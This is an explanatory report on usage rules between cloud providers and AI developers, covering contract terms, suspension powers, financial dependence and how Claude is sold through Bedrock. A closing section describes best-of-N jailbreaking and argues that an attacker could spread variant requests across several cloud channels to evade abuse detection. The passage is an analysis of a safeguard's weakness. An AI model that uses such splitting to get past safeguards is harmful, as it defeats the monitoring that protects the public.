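# Who Sets the Usage Rules When AI Developers Run Models on a Cloud Provider's Computers

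## Cloud providers, AI developers and the rules between them

A cloud provider owns or operates data centres and rents out their computing capacity. An AI developer trains frontier models, the most capable AI systems of their day, and runs them for paying users. Few AI developers own enough computers to do this, so most rent. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, rents from Amazon, Google and Microsoft among others. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has its largest contracts with Oracle and Microsoft.

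Large cloud providers publish a usage policy that lists what customers may not do with the service, and their contracts commonly allow them to cut off a customer who breaks it. The policy matters more to an AI developer than to a retailer that keeps its stock records in the cloud. The developer's models answer questions from millions of strangers, some of whom want help with crimes. Its staff may also test whether a model can break into computers, and from the outside these tests look much like real attacks. The cloud provider decides whether such conduct breaks the policy, and it may also be the developer's shareholder, sales agent and competitor.

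### Five layers and three arrangements

The lowest layer of an AI service is the building, with its power supply and cooling. The building houses the chips, which are either Nvidia's graphics processors (GPUs) or chips that cloud providers designed themselves, such as Google's tensor processing units (TPUs) and Amazon's Trainium. Cloud software runs on top of the chips. It divides the machines among customers, checks who is logging in, meters use, and can start or shut off a machine. The next layer is the model, which consists of its weights (the numbers set during training) and the program that runs them. The top layer is the application, the part a user sees, such as a chatbot, a coding tool or a bank's own system that sends questions to the model.

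Who controls which layer depends on the contract. Under a capacity lease, the AI developer rents a dedicated block of computers and runs its own software on them. The provider supplies the electricity, repairs and network connection. It has little need to know what the developer is computing, though it can still switch the machines off. With an ordinary cloud account, which any business can open, the customer uses the machines through the provider's software and shares the equipment with other tenants. The provider's standard terms apply unless the customer is big enough to negotiate.

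In a managed model service, the cloud provider offers the AI developer's model to its own customers. Amazon sells Claude this way through Bedrock. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* reports that the cloud company bills the customer, keeps a fee and passes the rest to Anthropic. A downstream customer is the person or organisation that uses the model, whether directly or through a cloud provider. In a managed service, the provider holds the downstream customer's account.

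The usual division looks like this, though individual contracts vary it.

| Layer | Capacity lease | Ordinary cloud account | Managed model service |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Building and power | Provider or its landlord | Provider or its landlord | Provider or its landlord |
| Chips | Provider or a leasing company owns them; AI developer has sole use | Provider, which allots them among tenants | Provider |
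| Cloud software | Largely the AI developer's own, above a thin layer of the provider's | Provider | Provider |
| Model | AI developer | AI developer | AI developer makes it; provider offers it to customers |
| Application | AI developer or downstream customer | AI developer or downstream customer | Downstream customer |

Two companies can have several of these arrangements at once. Anthropic trains and runs Claude on Amazon's machines, and Amazon resells Claude through Bedrock, so a dispute over one contract could easily affect the other.

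The top two rows of the table, for buildings and chips, are also less settled than they look, because cloud providers often rent their buildings. The Spokesman-Review's *AI data-center race builds $1 trillion lease burden for Big Tech* reports that Microsoft, Meta, Oracle, Amazon and Alphabet (Google's parent) have committed about $1.09 trillion to leases that have not yet begun, mostly for data centres. Oracle's leases generally run for 15 to 19 years, and the company has warned that they may outlast its contracts with the customers who use the buildings. Chips can be rented too. In one type of deal, a company set up for the purpose borrows money, buys chips and rents them to Anthropic, while the chipmaker Broadcom backs the debt.

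Some AI developers are starting to run their own hardware to escape some of these rules. *Don't expect supersize profits from Anthropic any time soon*, in the Hindustan Times, describes Anthropic Direct, an initiative under which the company procures chips itself and installs them in rented data centres. The Hindustan Times separately reported that Anthropic has taken a 20-year lease on a data campus in Kentucky. These arrangements replace the cloud provider with a landlord. A landlord or lender could in principle set its own conditions on use, but public accounts of these deals give sums and dates and include almost nothing about conduct.

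### Writing, interpreting, enforcing, reviewing

Controlling a layer does not by itself settle who has authority over a rule. Someone writes the rule, someone decides what it means in a particular case, and someone acts on that interpretation, perhaps by issuing a warning, suspending service (cutting it off temporarily while the contract continues) or ending the contract. Someone may also have the power to review the decision and reverse it.

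Suppose a cloud provider's usage policy forbids "activity that harms the security of any computer system". An AI developer has its newest model attack a replica of a bank's network, built by the developer's own staff, to measure how dangerous the model is. The wording leaves unclear whether a replica counts as "any computer system", so someone has to decide. If the provider's abuse team reads the clause broadly and stops the machines overnight, it has interpreted and enforced the rule in one step, and the developer's objection comes after the work has stopped. The decision might then be reviewed through a support ticket, a call between the two chief executives, arbitration or a court, or not at all. Economists call the power to decide whatever a contract leaves open "residual control". It usually belongs to the owner of the asset, here the provider.

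Different companies can hold the four powers. In September 2025 Anthropic barred companies majority-owned or controlled by Chinese entities from using Claude, wherever those companies are based. Anthropic wrote this rule alone. But many businesses buy Claude through a cloud account, and Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic blocks Chinese-controlled firms from Claude AI* noted that Anthropic had not yet explained how it would enforce the policy where global cloud resellers are involved. A developer that sells through a cloud provider may need the provider's customer records, or at least its cooperation, to enforce such a rule.

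Customers can break a usage rule even when it is clear who wrote it. Mint's *Anthropic's IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* reports that Anthropic estimates 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers who were violating its terms of service, probably including rival laboratories that trained their own models on Claude's answers. That share would be about $2 billion of the roughly $33 billion Anthropic took in over the first nine months of the year. The estimate does not separate direct sales from sales through cloud providers, so it cannot show where violations are more common.

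### What the rules protect

Some rules protect the shared computers and network. A customer that floods the network or attacks a neighboring machine harms every other customer, and the provider is best placed to notice. Other rules protect the provider's legal position, for instance by forbidding customers to store illegal material or serve people under sanctions. Others protect people outside the contract, such as the targets of fraud or malicious software. The rest protect somebody's commercial interest through exclusive dealing, limits on building a competing product, or priority when capacity runs short.

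When chips are scarce, the order in which a cloud provider allocates them matters a great deal. In January 2026 Microsoft said it allocates GPUs first to its own products, such as 365 Copilot, then to its internal research teams, and only then to customers of Azure, its cloud business, according to The Decoder's *Nearly half of Microsoft's commercial contract backlog is tied to OpenAI*. Such a rule need not appear in any usage policy, and a customer may never learn that it lost capacity to the provider's own product. The report describes Azure customers in general, and an AI developer with a contract for a fixed quantity of capacity may well have better protection.

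A large enough customer can also impose commercial restrictions on its supplier. *Risk Factors*, part of the share prospectus of a company that sells computing hardware and services to OpenAI, discloses that an agreement with OpenAI restricts the company from selling certain products to named OpenAI competitors.

Rules can be hard to sort into these groups. Anthropic gave "legal, regulatory, and security risks" as its reasons for the ownership ban, which puts the ban under both legal position and third parties. The ban also shut out competitors such as Alibaba, but Anthropic estimated that it would lose revenue in the low hundreds of millions of dollars, which counts against a purely commercial reading. One rough test for a cloud provider's rule is whether the provider would still want it if it sold no AI model of its own. It would clearly still want a ban on attacking neighbouring machines,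 but not a queue that puts its own AI products at the front. The test has to cover enforcement as well as wording, since a provider could apply a legitimate security rule strictly to a rival and leniently to everyone else.

### Who depends on whom

The most detailed figures on these relationships come from Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files with the US securities regulator before offering shares to the public. The filing is dated 26 October 2026, and the shares began trading on 19 November.

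Anthropic's spending commitments to its cloud providers are very large and hard to leave. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* lists them by supplier. Anthropic must spend at least $114.5 billion with Google between April 2026 and July 2033, at least $110 billion with Amazon between May 2026 and April 2036, and at least $44.9 billion with Microsoft between November 2026 and May 2033. It owes these minimums, which total $269.4 billion, whether or not it uses the capacity. It held $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September. The October filing left the table of total obligations blank, as The National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1* discusses. An amendment a week later put the total at $895.4 billion, nearly all of it for computing and infrastructure.

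Anthropic can end each of the three big cloud contracts if the supplier commits a material breach and fails to repair it, according to AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026). It can also drop parts of the Microsoft deal that Microsoft does not deliver. Its right to end a contract for breach therefore depends largely on how "material" is interpreted. Anthropic's own customers have far more freedom, and many can reduce their usage or leave with little or no notice, according to Herrera and Kahn's *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (2026). If service on a provider's machines were interrupted, Anthropic could lose customers quickly and might still owe its fixed payments, depending on what each contract says about payment during an outage or a suspension.

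Anthropic also depends on cloud providers for sales. In 2025 it made 47% of its sales, about $2.16 billion, through Amazon's and Google's cloud platforms, according to Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026). Reuters calculated that the platforms kept about 16 cents of each dollar. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft* reports that, with Microsoft included, the share was 48% in the first half of 2026, up from 11% in 2023. A provider that stopped offering Claude would therefore close a sales channel, even if it kept renting computers to Anthropic.

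Amazon and Google have also invested in Anthropic, about $18 billion and $23 billion respectively, and both have promised more on conditions. At the offer price, each held a stake worth over $100 billion, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Their shares give them less say than one would expect from stakes that large. Anthropic's S-1 states that its Class N shares, which carry no vote on ordinary matters, are held mainly by strategic business partners. TheZvi, a newsletter that examined the filing closely, names Google and Amazon among the holders. The seven founders together control 50.1% of the ordinary vote. A cloud provider that wants to influence how Anthropic behaves could probably do more through its contracts and its machines than through its shares.

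Anthropic warns investors of this danger in its prospectus. It describes the cloud providers as "investors, customers, distribution partners and competitors". It says that they can see its pricing and commercial terms, that they could favour their own models, and that conflicts of interest could "adversely affect our access to compute". Moving its work to other suppliers would be "costly" and "time-consuming". Companies use a prospectus to list whatever might go wrong, partly to guard against later lawsuits, and Anthropic's list fills 93 pages. These passages therefore show that Anthropic sees the danger, but they are not evidence that a provider has acted on it. Anthropic also spreads its work over four families of chips, which gives it alternatives, though it does not disclose how much runs on each.

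OpenAI has published no prospectus, so outsiders have to piece together its position from suppliers' filings and press reports. *730 Milliarden versprochen, 50 Milliarden Umsatz* (2026), an article on a German investor site, puts its commitments at more than $730 billion, including about $300 billion to Oracle, $250 billion to Microsoft and $138 billion to Amazon. Many of those amounts are upper limits. OpenAI's annualised revenue is about $50 billion. AIStockWire found no public document showing whether $688 billion of OpenAI's contracts can be cancelled.

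OpenAI and Microsoft depend heavily on each other, but OpenAI depends more. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, reports from OpenAI's leaked 2025 accounts that close to half of its $34 billion in costs went to Microsoft. Microsoft booked $24.1 billion from OpenAI in the year to June 2026. The Business Times' *OpenAI accounted for likely 70% of Microsoft's AI sales, disclosures show* puts that at roughly 70% of Microsoft's AI sales but under 10% of its total revenue. Microsoft could lose OpenAI and remain a very large company. Oracle is more exposed, because OpenAI's contract may make up about 45% of its order backlog and Oracle borrowed heavily to build for it.

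Figures like these make a total cut-off look unlikely, because the provider would lose its revenue from the developer and, where it holds shares in the developer, part of its investment. Smaller acts are harder to rule out, because a provider can deliver capacity late, read a clause narrowly, suspend one account for a week or hint at any of these during a negotiation without putting the whole contract at risk. Mutual dependence also doesn't settle who is right when the two sides read a rule differently.

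When an AI developer runs models on a cloud provider's computers, who may write, interpret and enforce the usage rules, and can the developer have a rule or a decision to cut off its access reviewed by anyone other than the provider? The provider's ownership of the machines is an argument for letting it decide, and the argument is strong where a rule protects the equipment or other customers. It is weaker when the provider also sells a rival model, holds the developer's customer accounts and has tied the developer to a contract that runs into the 2030s. The answer may also differ for writing, interpreting, enforcing and reviewing the rules. A provider could have good grounds to write a rule and act on it in an emergency, but poor grounds to be the final judge of whether it acted fairly.

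## What providers' contracts let them do to an AI developer

A cloud provider's powers over an AI developer start with its standard agreement, the contract any customer accepts by opening an account. Large developers negotiate, but the standard agreement shows what the provider asks for by default.

AWS, Amazon's cloud business, last revised its customer agreement on 1 June 2026 (AWS, 2026). A customer accepts it by clicking a button or just by using a service. AWS last updated the accompanying usage policy in July 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT came out, and the policy has no clause about AI (AWS, 2021). Google Cloud reissued its main terms in October 2025 and has amended them several times since (Google Cloud, 2025). Its usage policy is a separate document. For Azure, Microsoft still publishes a subscription agreement dated March 2019. Microsoft's usage policy is a short passage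 in a much longer document, *For Online Services*.

| | AWS | Google Cloud | Microsoft |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Version | June 2026 agreement, 2021 usage policy | October 2025 terms | 2019 agreement, early 2025 usage policy |
| Disrupting an outside system | Specific ban | General bans on illegality and violating others' rights | Specific ban |
| Responsibility for end users | Customer answers for their acts | Customer must ensure they comply | Customer must ensure they comply |
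| New usage rule takes effect | On posting | Usually 30 days after posting | When the subscription renews |
| Warning before suspension | None beyond the notice itself; 2 business days for prohibited content | 24 hours for a policy breach, with wide exceptions | Yes, unless Microsoft reasonably sees urgency |
| Promise to restore service | None | Once the cause is resolved | Once the cause has ended |
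| Time to fix a breach before termination | 30 days, or none if no remedy is possible | 30 days, with an exception added in September 2026 | 60 days from suspension |
| Provider's termination for convenience | 30 days' notice | 30 days' notice | None for paid subscriptions in the termination clause |
| Cap on damages | 12 months' fees | 12 months' fees | 12 months' fees |
| Appeal in the suspension clause | None | None | None |

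### What a developer may not do

AWS forbids customers to violate the security, integrity or availability of any network, computer system or application, whoever owns it. Microsoft forbids them to try to break into or disrupt "any service, device, data, account or network". Google Cloud's equivalent ban covers only Google's own services and equipment. A Google customer that knocks someone else's website offline breaks the policy only if it also breaks a more general ban, such as those on illegal activity and violating others' legal rights.

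These differences matter when a developer tests a model by having it attack the developer's own replica of a bank's network. Microsoft bans "unauthorized" access, so the developer has a good argument that it complied, because it authorised the access itself. The AWS wording has no such qualifier, so the developer would have to argue that an attack doesn't violate a system's security if the system's owner agreed to it. That seems right, but AWS could reject the argument. The test complies with Google's policy as long as the model stays inside the replica. If the model starts probing the cloud software around the replica, Google's ban on testing its services for vulnerabilities applies.

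AWS also says that when it assesses a suspected violation, it may consider the customer's "ability and willingness to comply", including the customer's processes for preventing and removing prohibited activity. An AI developer with its own usage policy, a monitoring team and records of banned accounts can point to all of these. But AWS only says it may consider them, so the developer can't insist that it does.

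All three providers hold the customer responsible for the people who use its product. AWS goes furthest, because it treats anything the customer permits or facilitates as the customer's own act and requires the customer to suspend an offending end user immediately on learning of a violation. A retailer with a few dozen staff accounts can easily meet these terms, but an AI developer can't, because any one of its millions of users could put it in breach. Google's terms are easier to meet in one respect, because they require "commercially reasonable efforts" to prevent and end unauthorised use, but they also require customers to ensure that end users comply.

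A provider that sold no AI model of its own would still want nearly all of these bans. One exception is in Microsoft's terms for its generative AI services, which as of early 2025 barred customers from using the services' output to train a model that does substantially the same job as a Microsoft AI service. Microsoft (2026) updated its rules on responsible AI use in May 2026. The training ban applies to Microsoft's AI products, so it would not affect a developer that only rents machines and runs its own model on them.

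### How the rules change

A new AWS rule can bind a customer as soon as AWS posts it. AWS reserves the right to change the agreement and its policies at any time, and makes customers responsible for checking its website for changes. But in the same agreement it promises 12 months' notice before it withdraws an important function, 90 days before it worsens a service guarantee and 30 days before it raises a price.

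Google Cloud may make only "commercially reasonable" changes to its usage policy, and these normally take effect 30 days after posting. Microsoft keeps its terms fixed for the length of a subscription. This gives a customer with a three-year subscription substantial protection, but under the 2019 agreement a pay-as-you-go subscription renews every month on whatever terms Microsoft has posted by then.

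Most changes to providers' terms are minor. A log kept by Google Cloud (2026) lists five revisions of its main terms between October 2025 and June 2026, one of which only updated a product's name. A revision in September 2026 mattered more. ConductAtlas (2026), which tracks changes to companies' terms, published the old and new wording. Under the old wording, either party could terminate if the other committed a material breach and didn't fix it within 30 days. Google may now also terminate immediately if it "reasonably determines" that a customer's breach can't be cured. Customers did not get a matching right against Google. AWS already had a similar power.

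### From suspension to termination

AWS may suspend all or part of a customer's service immediately, on notice, if it reasonably determines that the customer's or an end user's conduct poses a security risk to anyone, could harm AWS's systems or other customers, or "could subject" AWS or a third party to liability. It can do this even if the customer has broken no rule. If an AI developer has millions of users, the conduct of at least one will probably meet one of these conditions on any given day. AWS would therefore nearly always have contractual grounds to suspend a large AI developer, so it must have other reasons not to, such as the revenue it would lose.

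The main limit in the text is the word "reasonably", which lets an arbitrator or judge ask afterwards whether a sensible provider could have reached the same conclusion from what AWS knew. AWS can meet that standard more easily than it could prove that the security risk was real. The wording on termination is a little stricter. AWS may skip the 30-day wait if the problem "is not capable of being remedied", and the sentence does not leave that question to AWS's reasonable judgement, whereas Google's September revision leaves it to Google's.

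AWS's separate service terms give a developer one counter-argument. If a customer's content breaks the law or the usage policy, AWS will notify the customer and may ask the customer to remove it. If the customer doesn't act within two business days, AWS may remove the content itself, and may suspend the service only to the extent that it can't remove the content. The service terms override the main agreement where the two conflict, so a developer accused of hosting a prohibited file could argue that it was entitled to two business days to act. AWS would probably reply that the two-day rule applies to stored content, and that a running program that threatens someone falls under the main agreement.

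Google Cloud promises to notify a customer that violates its usage policy, and to suspend the customer only if it fails to correct the violation within 24 hours. But the next clause overrides that promise and allows immediate suspension of a customer that breaches the restrictions in section 3.3, which include a ban on using the services in violation of the usage policy. Read literally, this makes every policy violation a breach of section 3.3, so Google could always suspend immediately. A judge might resist a reading that leaves the 24-hour promise with no effect, but the developer would already be suspended when it made that argument.

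Microsoft gives customers the most protection of the three, at least in its 2019 text. It suspends only "the minimum necessary part" of the service, only for as long as the reason lasts, and warns the customer first unless it reasonably believes it must act at once. The customer then has 60 days to fix the problem. However, developers with recurring incidents are still at risk, because Microsoft may terminate a subscription after more than two suspensions in any 12 months, even if the customer fixed each problem promptly.

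When Google suspends a project, it shuts down the project's running workloads, locks users out and emails the project's owners, according to Google Cloud's *Project suspension guidelines*. A training run would lose whatever it had computed since its last saved copy, and a chatbot would stop answering. Google offers tools for regaining access, which are the closest thing to an internal appeal in these documents. But the customer is still asking Google to reconsider, and the main terms don't give the customer a right to a decision by someone who was not involved in the suspension.

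A developer can also lose its files when a provider terminates its contract. AWS normally keeps a former customer's content for 30 days and lets the customer retrieve it once all bills are paid, but it doesn't promise this if it ends the contract for cause. Microsoft may delete the data immediately if the customer doesn't fix the problem that put its contract at risk within 60 days. An AI developer's files may include the weights of its newest model, so a copy on another company's machines is more valuable to it than most of its rights under the contract.

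AWS may also end the agreement immediately if a partner that supplies technology for its services ends their relationship. It may do the same to comply with the law or with "requests of governmental entities", a phrase broad enough to include requests that have no legal force.

### What a wrongful cut-off costs the provider

All three providers cap their liability at roughly what the customer paid in the previous 12 months. An AI developer that pays $1 billion a month could in theory recover up to $12 billion.

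The exclusions matter far more than the cap. Suppose AWS wrongly suspends this developer for three days, and the developer loses $200 million in sales and several large customers. AWS's contract excludes liability for lost profits, revenue, customers and goodwill, and separately excludes any liability for the service being unavailable. The developer would probably recover none of the $200 million under the contract. AWS normally owes credits under its service guarantees when machines go down, but not for a period of suspension. It may also charge fees the customer incurs during the suspension. Google Cloud and Microsoft also exclude lost revenue.

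Some contracts lift their limits on liability when the provider does wrong deliberately. AWS lifts its caps and exclusions for gross negligence and wilful misconduct if the customer's account is in the European Union. Another Microsoft standard contract, the Customer Agreement, has a similar exception in a copy that Microsoft supplied for UK procurement. An EU developer that could prove AWS had shut it down in bad faith, say to help a rival model, might therefore claim its full losses. An American developer on the standard AWS terms has no such clause and would have to rely on general law, which also limits these contracts in some ways.

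The provider therefore risks little money when it suspends a customer by mistake. If it wrongly leaves a customer running, a third party may sue it, although the agreements limit this risk too by passing much of the cost to the customer. AWS requires customers to cover its losses from third-party claims about their use of the service, and to pay hourly for the time its employees spend answering related subpoenas. These incentives favour suspending a customer before investigating, unless the customer is large enough for its fees to matter.

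### What large developers negotiate

A signed contract can replace the standard terms. Google Cloud states that its online terms do not apply to a customer that has signed an offline version for the same account. A customer on the standard terms can still change them through an order form, which overrides both the main terms and the usage policy if they conflict. A sentence in an order form could permit attacks on replica networks, or require Google to telephone a named person before it suspends anything. An AI developer with a dedicated block of machines can also reasonably argue for narrowing the provider's suspension rights, since there are no other customers on those machines for it to harm.

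The publicly known terms mostly concern money and the right to leave. CoreWeave, which specialises in renting out GPUs, reported in its 2025 share prospectus that most of its revenue came from take-or-pay contracts, under which customers owe the agreed sum whether or not they use the capacity. OpenAI committed up to $22.4 billion to CoreWeave in three agreements during 2025. Anthropic's minimum commitments to Google, Amazon and Microsoft work much like take-or-pay contracts.

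An ordinary AWS customer may close its account at any time, for any reason. A developer under a take-or-pay contract has given up that freedom, presumably in return for a better price and a guaranteed supply of chips. Anthropic can leave its three big cloud contracts over an unrepaired material breach, which is close to what the standard agreements already allow. For usage rules, it matters more whether the suppliers gave up their own right to terminate for convenience, and this is unclear from the public descriptions of those three contracts.

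Anthropic's agreements with SpaceX are unusual because their notice terms are public. SpaceX rents capacity to Anthropic and also owns the maker of Grok, a rival model. Under the June 2026 terms, Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month, and the agreement allows termination on 90 days' notice after the first three months. The earliest exit was therefore about six months from the start, after roughly $7.5 billion in payments at the full rate. Under the October terms, Anthropic pays about $3.1 billion a month, up to a total of $120.5 billion, which would take a little over three years to reach. Notice under those terms cannot be given before dates in January and March 2027.

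The $120.5 billion is therefore a maximum, and how much of it either company can count on depends on the notice clause. Ninety days is three times the notice AWS and Google give their ordinary customers, but it is still a short time to replace capacity costing more than a billion dollars a month when chips are scarce. A provider that can end the contract on notice also has little need for a usage policy, because if it objects to something the developer has done, it can give 90 days' notice without citing a rule. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, has spoken publicly about reclaiming the compute, and a notice right would let SpaceX do so without having to prove a reason.

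SpaceX described these terms in its securities filings but did not file the agreements, and it explained why to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). US rules require companies to file many of their material contracts, but exempt much ordinary business and let companies black out confidential details that are not material to investors. The rules are meant to inform shareholders, who care mainly about price and duration. A clause on who decides whether a security test broke the usage policy could be very important to the developer without being material to investors.

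### An incident under two contracts

Suppose an AI developer rents servers on an ordinary cloud account and uses them to run several hundred agents, copies of a model that browse the web and act without a person directing each step. The agents are supposed to practise booking flights on a copy of an airline's website, but someone enters the wrong address and they go to a real airline's website instead. They make thousands of false bookings and slow the site to a halt. The airline's engineers trace the traffic to the cloud provider's network and complain to the provider, which may well hear about the problem before the developer does.

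If the provider is AWS, it can suspend the service within the first hour and email the developer notice at the same time, because the agents plainly pose a risk to a third party and could expose AWS to a claim. The notice counts as received when AWS sends it, even if nobody reads it. AWS could stop only the servers running the agents, and a sensible abuse team would, but the agreement also lets it suspend everything in the account, including an unrelated chatbot with paying customers. The developer has no right to be heard first. The most useful thing it can do is stop the agents itself and tell AWS. It must send any formal notice to AWS by fax, courier, registered or certified mail, or hand delivery.

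Google Cloud would have more difficulty justifying a suspension in that first hour. It may suspend immediately to protect its own services or its other customers, but that covers the airline only if the airline's website runs on Google's cloud. The specific ban on disruption doesn't help for the same reason. Google has to argue that the developer used its services *to* violate the airline's rights or for something unlawful, and the developer will answer that it made a typing error and had no such purpose. AWS can avoid this argument because it needs to show only a risk, not the violation that Google needs on these facts. If Google finds a violation, it can either ask for a correction and wait 24 hours or suspend immediately under section 3.3.

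By the end of the first day, the agents have stopped and the airline's site is working again. A developer that received Google's 24-hour request has met it and should avoid suspension. If Google instead suspended the service immediately, it must lift the suspension once the cause is resolved. It must also explain the basis for the suspension as soon as reasonably possible, if the developer asks and the law allows. AWS does not promise when it will restore service. The developer can show AWS what went wrong, describe the new check on addresses and wait for a reply, possibly while still paying for storage.

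AWS may end the contract if the problem remains 30 days after suspension, or sooner if it can't be fixed. Since September, Google has been able to do much the same if the breach is material. Either company might argue that nobody can undo thousands of false bookings. The developer would say that the remedy for a mistake is to stop it, pay for the damage and prevent another. Neither provider has to win this argument, because both can end the contract on 30 days' notice without giving a reason. Either could therefore drop the developer in about the same time even if the incident broke no rule.

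The developer's options are slower. An American customer of AWS must send a letter announcing its claim and then go to arbitration. The arbitrator can order AWS to restore service, but courts have only limited power to review the decision. A Google customer can sue in Santa Clara County, California, and ask a judge for an order. Meanwhile, the airline may also sue. AWS would expect the developer to pay for AWS's defence against almost any claim arising from the developer's use of the service. Google would expect the same if the claim arose from the developer's application or from a breach of the usage policy.

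If a downstream customer had launched the agents through the developer's product, the developer's position under the AWS agreement would be almost the same, because AWS treats the customer's conduct as the developer's own. The developer must also cut the customer off immediately once it knows what the customer did. It would then be enforcing AWS's rule against someone who may never have read it and who has no contract with AWS under which to complain.

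### Unpublished terms and unreported decisions

The clauses that would govern this incident probably don't apply to the largest AI developers. A capacity lease might let the provider stop only the offending machines, or require a call between senior staff first. It might equally incorporate the standard usage policy by reference and leave the suspension clause unchanged. An outsider can't tell which without seeing the signed contract.

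Enforcement is also hidden, partly because the agreements limit what customers can say publicly. AWS forbids customers from publicly discussing the agreement or their use of its services. With a few exceptions, Google Cloud requires written consent before either side issues a statement or post about the customer's use. A developer that has just regained access has little reason to risk breaching those clauses by describing what happened. AWS customers in several countries, including Brazil, India and Australia, also agree to keep the existence of any arbitration confidential, although the clause for American customers doesn't require this.

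This secrecy makes unequal treatment hard to detect. Nothing in the AWS or Google suspension clauses requires the provider to treat similar customers alike, and under both companies' terms, failing to enforce a right does not waive it. If a developer learned that it had been suspended for conduct the provider had tolerated in a rival, it could offer the comparison as evidence that the decision was unreasonable, but the unequal treatment would not by itself break the contract.

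## Rules that AI developers set for models sold through a cloud provider

An AI developer that rents a cloud provider's computers must follow the provider's rules. When that provider also sells the developer's model, the developer sets rules too, which the provider's customers must follow and the provider must help enforce.

### Two usage policies for one customer

A hospital that keeps its records on AWS can use Claude through Bedrock, Amazon's managed model service, and pay for it on its usual AWS bill. According to AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock*, Anthropic sells the model, and customers accept Anthropic's commercial terms by using it. Those terms include Anthropic's usage policy and its list of supported countries. The hospital's agreement with AWS also applies. By contrast, AWS itself sells the Qwen models on Bedrock, which the Chinese company Alibaba developed,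 and Alibaba's licences apply as additional terms.

Either Anthropic or AWS can suspend the hospital's access. Anthropic may do so if it reasonably believes that the hospital or one of its users has broken the usage policy. According to *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, AWS runs automated checks for violations of its own rules and the model developer's. AWS may suspend access to one model or to all of Bedrock if the customer breaks the applicable rules or doesn't answer AWS's emails. AWS therefore sometimes has to interpret Anthropic's policy.

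The hospital has to satisfy both policies, so in practice the stricter rule applies where they differ. Permission from one company doesn't bind the other. If the hospital hires a security firm to attack its network with Claude's help, Anthropic might approve the work, but AWS could still object under its own ban on violating the security of any network. In guidance for public-sector customers, AWS says that some of the restrictions developers set are absolute, and that customers can ask the developer for an exception to others. AWS leaves the decision on those exceptions to the developer.

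Anthropic may also suspend a customer if a vendor stops supplying something Anthropic needs to serve that customer. If AWS suspended Anthropic, the hospital could lose Claude over a dispute it had no part in, and Anthropic's terms exclude any liability for the resulting losses.

To challenge a decision by Anthropic, the hospital must first try to settle the matter informally for 45 days. It can then go to a single arbitrator, in San Francisco or, for European customers, in Dublin. Either side can also ask for a court order without waiting. A complaint about AWS's decision falls under a different contract with its own procedure, so the hospital needs to know which company suspended it before complaining.

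AWS also offers a similarly named service, Claude Platform on AWS. AWS handles the billing, but Anthropic processes the prompts outside AWS, in a location of its choosing. Anthropic's March 2024 terms for Claude on Google Cloud bound customers to its usage policy (Anthropic, 2024). Anthropic received data about how much they used Claude but not the content of their prompts.

Microsoft has a licence to OpenAI's technology and runs OpenAI's models on Azure as a Microsoft service, under Microsoft's own code of conduct. According to its 2025 documentation, OpenAI did not receive customers' prompts, and Microsoft employees carried out any human review. OpenAI had much less direct control over those customers than Anthropic has over customers who buy Claude through Bedrock.

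### Knowing who the customer is

According to NDTV Profit, Anthropic acknowledges in its share prospectus that customer verification varies with how customers access its models, which may limit its ability to keep malicious users out.

Anthropic's ban on Chinese-controlled companies counts indirect as well as direct ownership, according to CNA's *AI giant Anthropic expands restrictions on Chinese entities*. If a Singapore company with a 60% Chinese shareholder opened an AWS account and turned on Claude, it would break Anthropic's rule but not AWS's usage policy, which restricts conduct and has no equivalent rule about ownership. However, AWS would be the one holding the company's billing details.

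AWS may give Anthropic information about a customer's use of Claude, but not the content. ConductAtlas (2026) found that a June 2026 change to AWS's terms also lets AWS pass on metadata in requests to certain Anthropic products, such as the coding tool Claude Code. The metadata shows which product a customer is using, but probably not who owns the customer. Anthropic can demand proof of identity, and its terms require the customer to cooperate, but Anthropic needs a reason to ask first.

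Anthropic accepts this weakness to gain sales. Reuters reported that the company told investors the cloud platforms' sales networks help it reach customers at a scale that a single company would struggle to match.

### The 30-day retention rule

In June 2026 Anthropic began requiring that, by default, every prompt to its most capable models and every answer from them be kept for 30 days. The requirement applies on every platform that offers these models. Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists six of them, including Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5.

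Retaining prompts helps detect attacks that are visible only across many requests. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden request, hoping one will work. A system that checks each prompt and then deletes it could easily miss the pattern.

In an earlier version of its abuse documentation, AWS told Bedrock customers that its checks were fully automated, with no human review and no storage of prompts or answers. But when Fable 5 arrived on 9 June, Bedrock customers could use it only if they let AWS send their prompts and answers to Anthropic, which could keep them for 30 days and have people review them. Securosis, a security research firm, argued that Bedrock had stopped being a neutral broker and become a "passthrough".

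AWS has since changed the arrangement. According to AWS's *Data retention*, it now keeps the data itself, its own staff do any human review, and Anthropic receives none of the content. The customer must still switch retention on, or Bedrock refuses the request. AWS says some developers require it to conduct human review "as a condition of access to their models". So Anthropic no longer sees the prompts but still requires that someone be able to review them. It is unclear whether AWS or Anthropic asked for the change.

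| Channel | What is kept by default for up to 30 days | Where it is kept |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fable models on Bedrock | All prompts and answers | AWS |
| Fable models through Claude Platform on AWS | All prompts and answers | Anthropic |
| Fable models on Google Cloud | All prompts and answers | Google Cloud |
| Fable models in Microsoft Foundry | All prompts and answers | Anthropic's documentation names no location |
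| OpenAI's proprietary models on Bedrock | Traffic that automated classifiers flag | AWS |

Splitting the records this way probably weakens the safeguard. An attacker could send a hundred variations of a request through Bedrock, a hundred through Google Cloud and a hundred directly to Anthropic. If each company searches only its own records, each will see only a third of the requests. Anthropic states that its enforcement systems apply to all traffic, which seems to conflict with AWS's promise not to share content. Both statements could be true if Anthropic supplies the detection software and AWS runs it.

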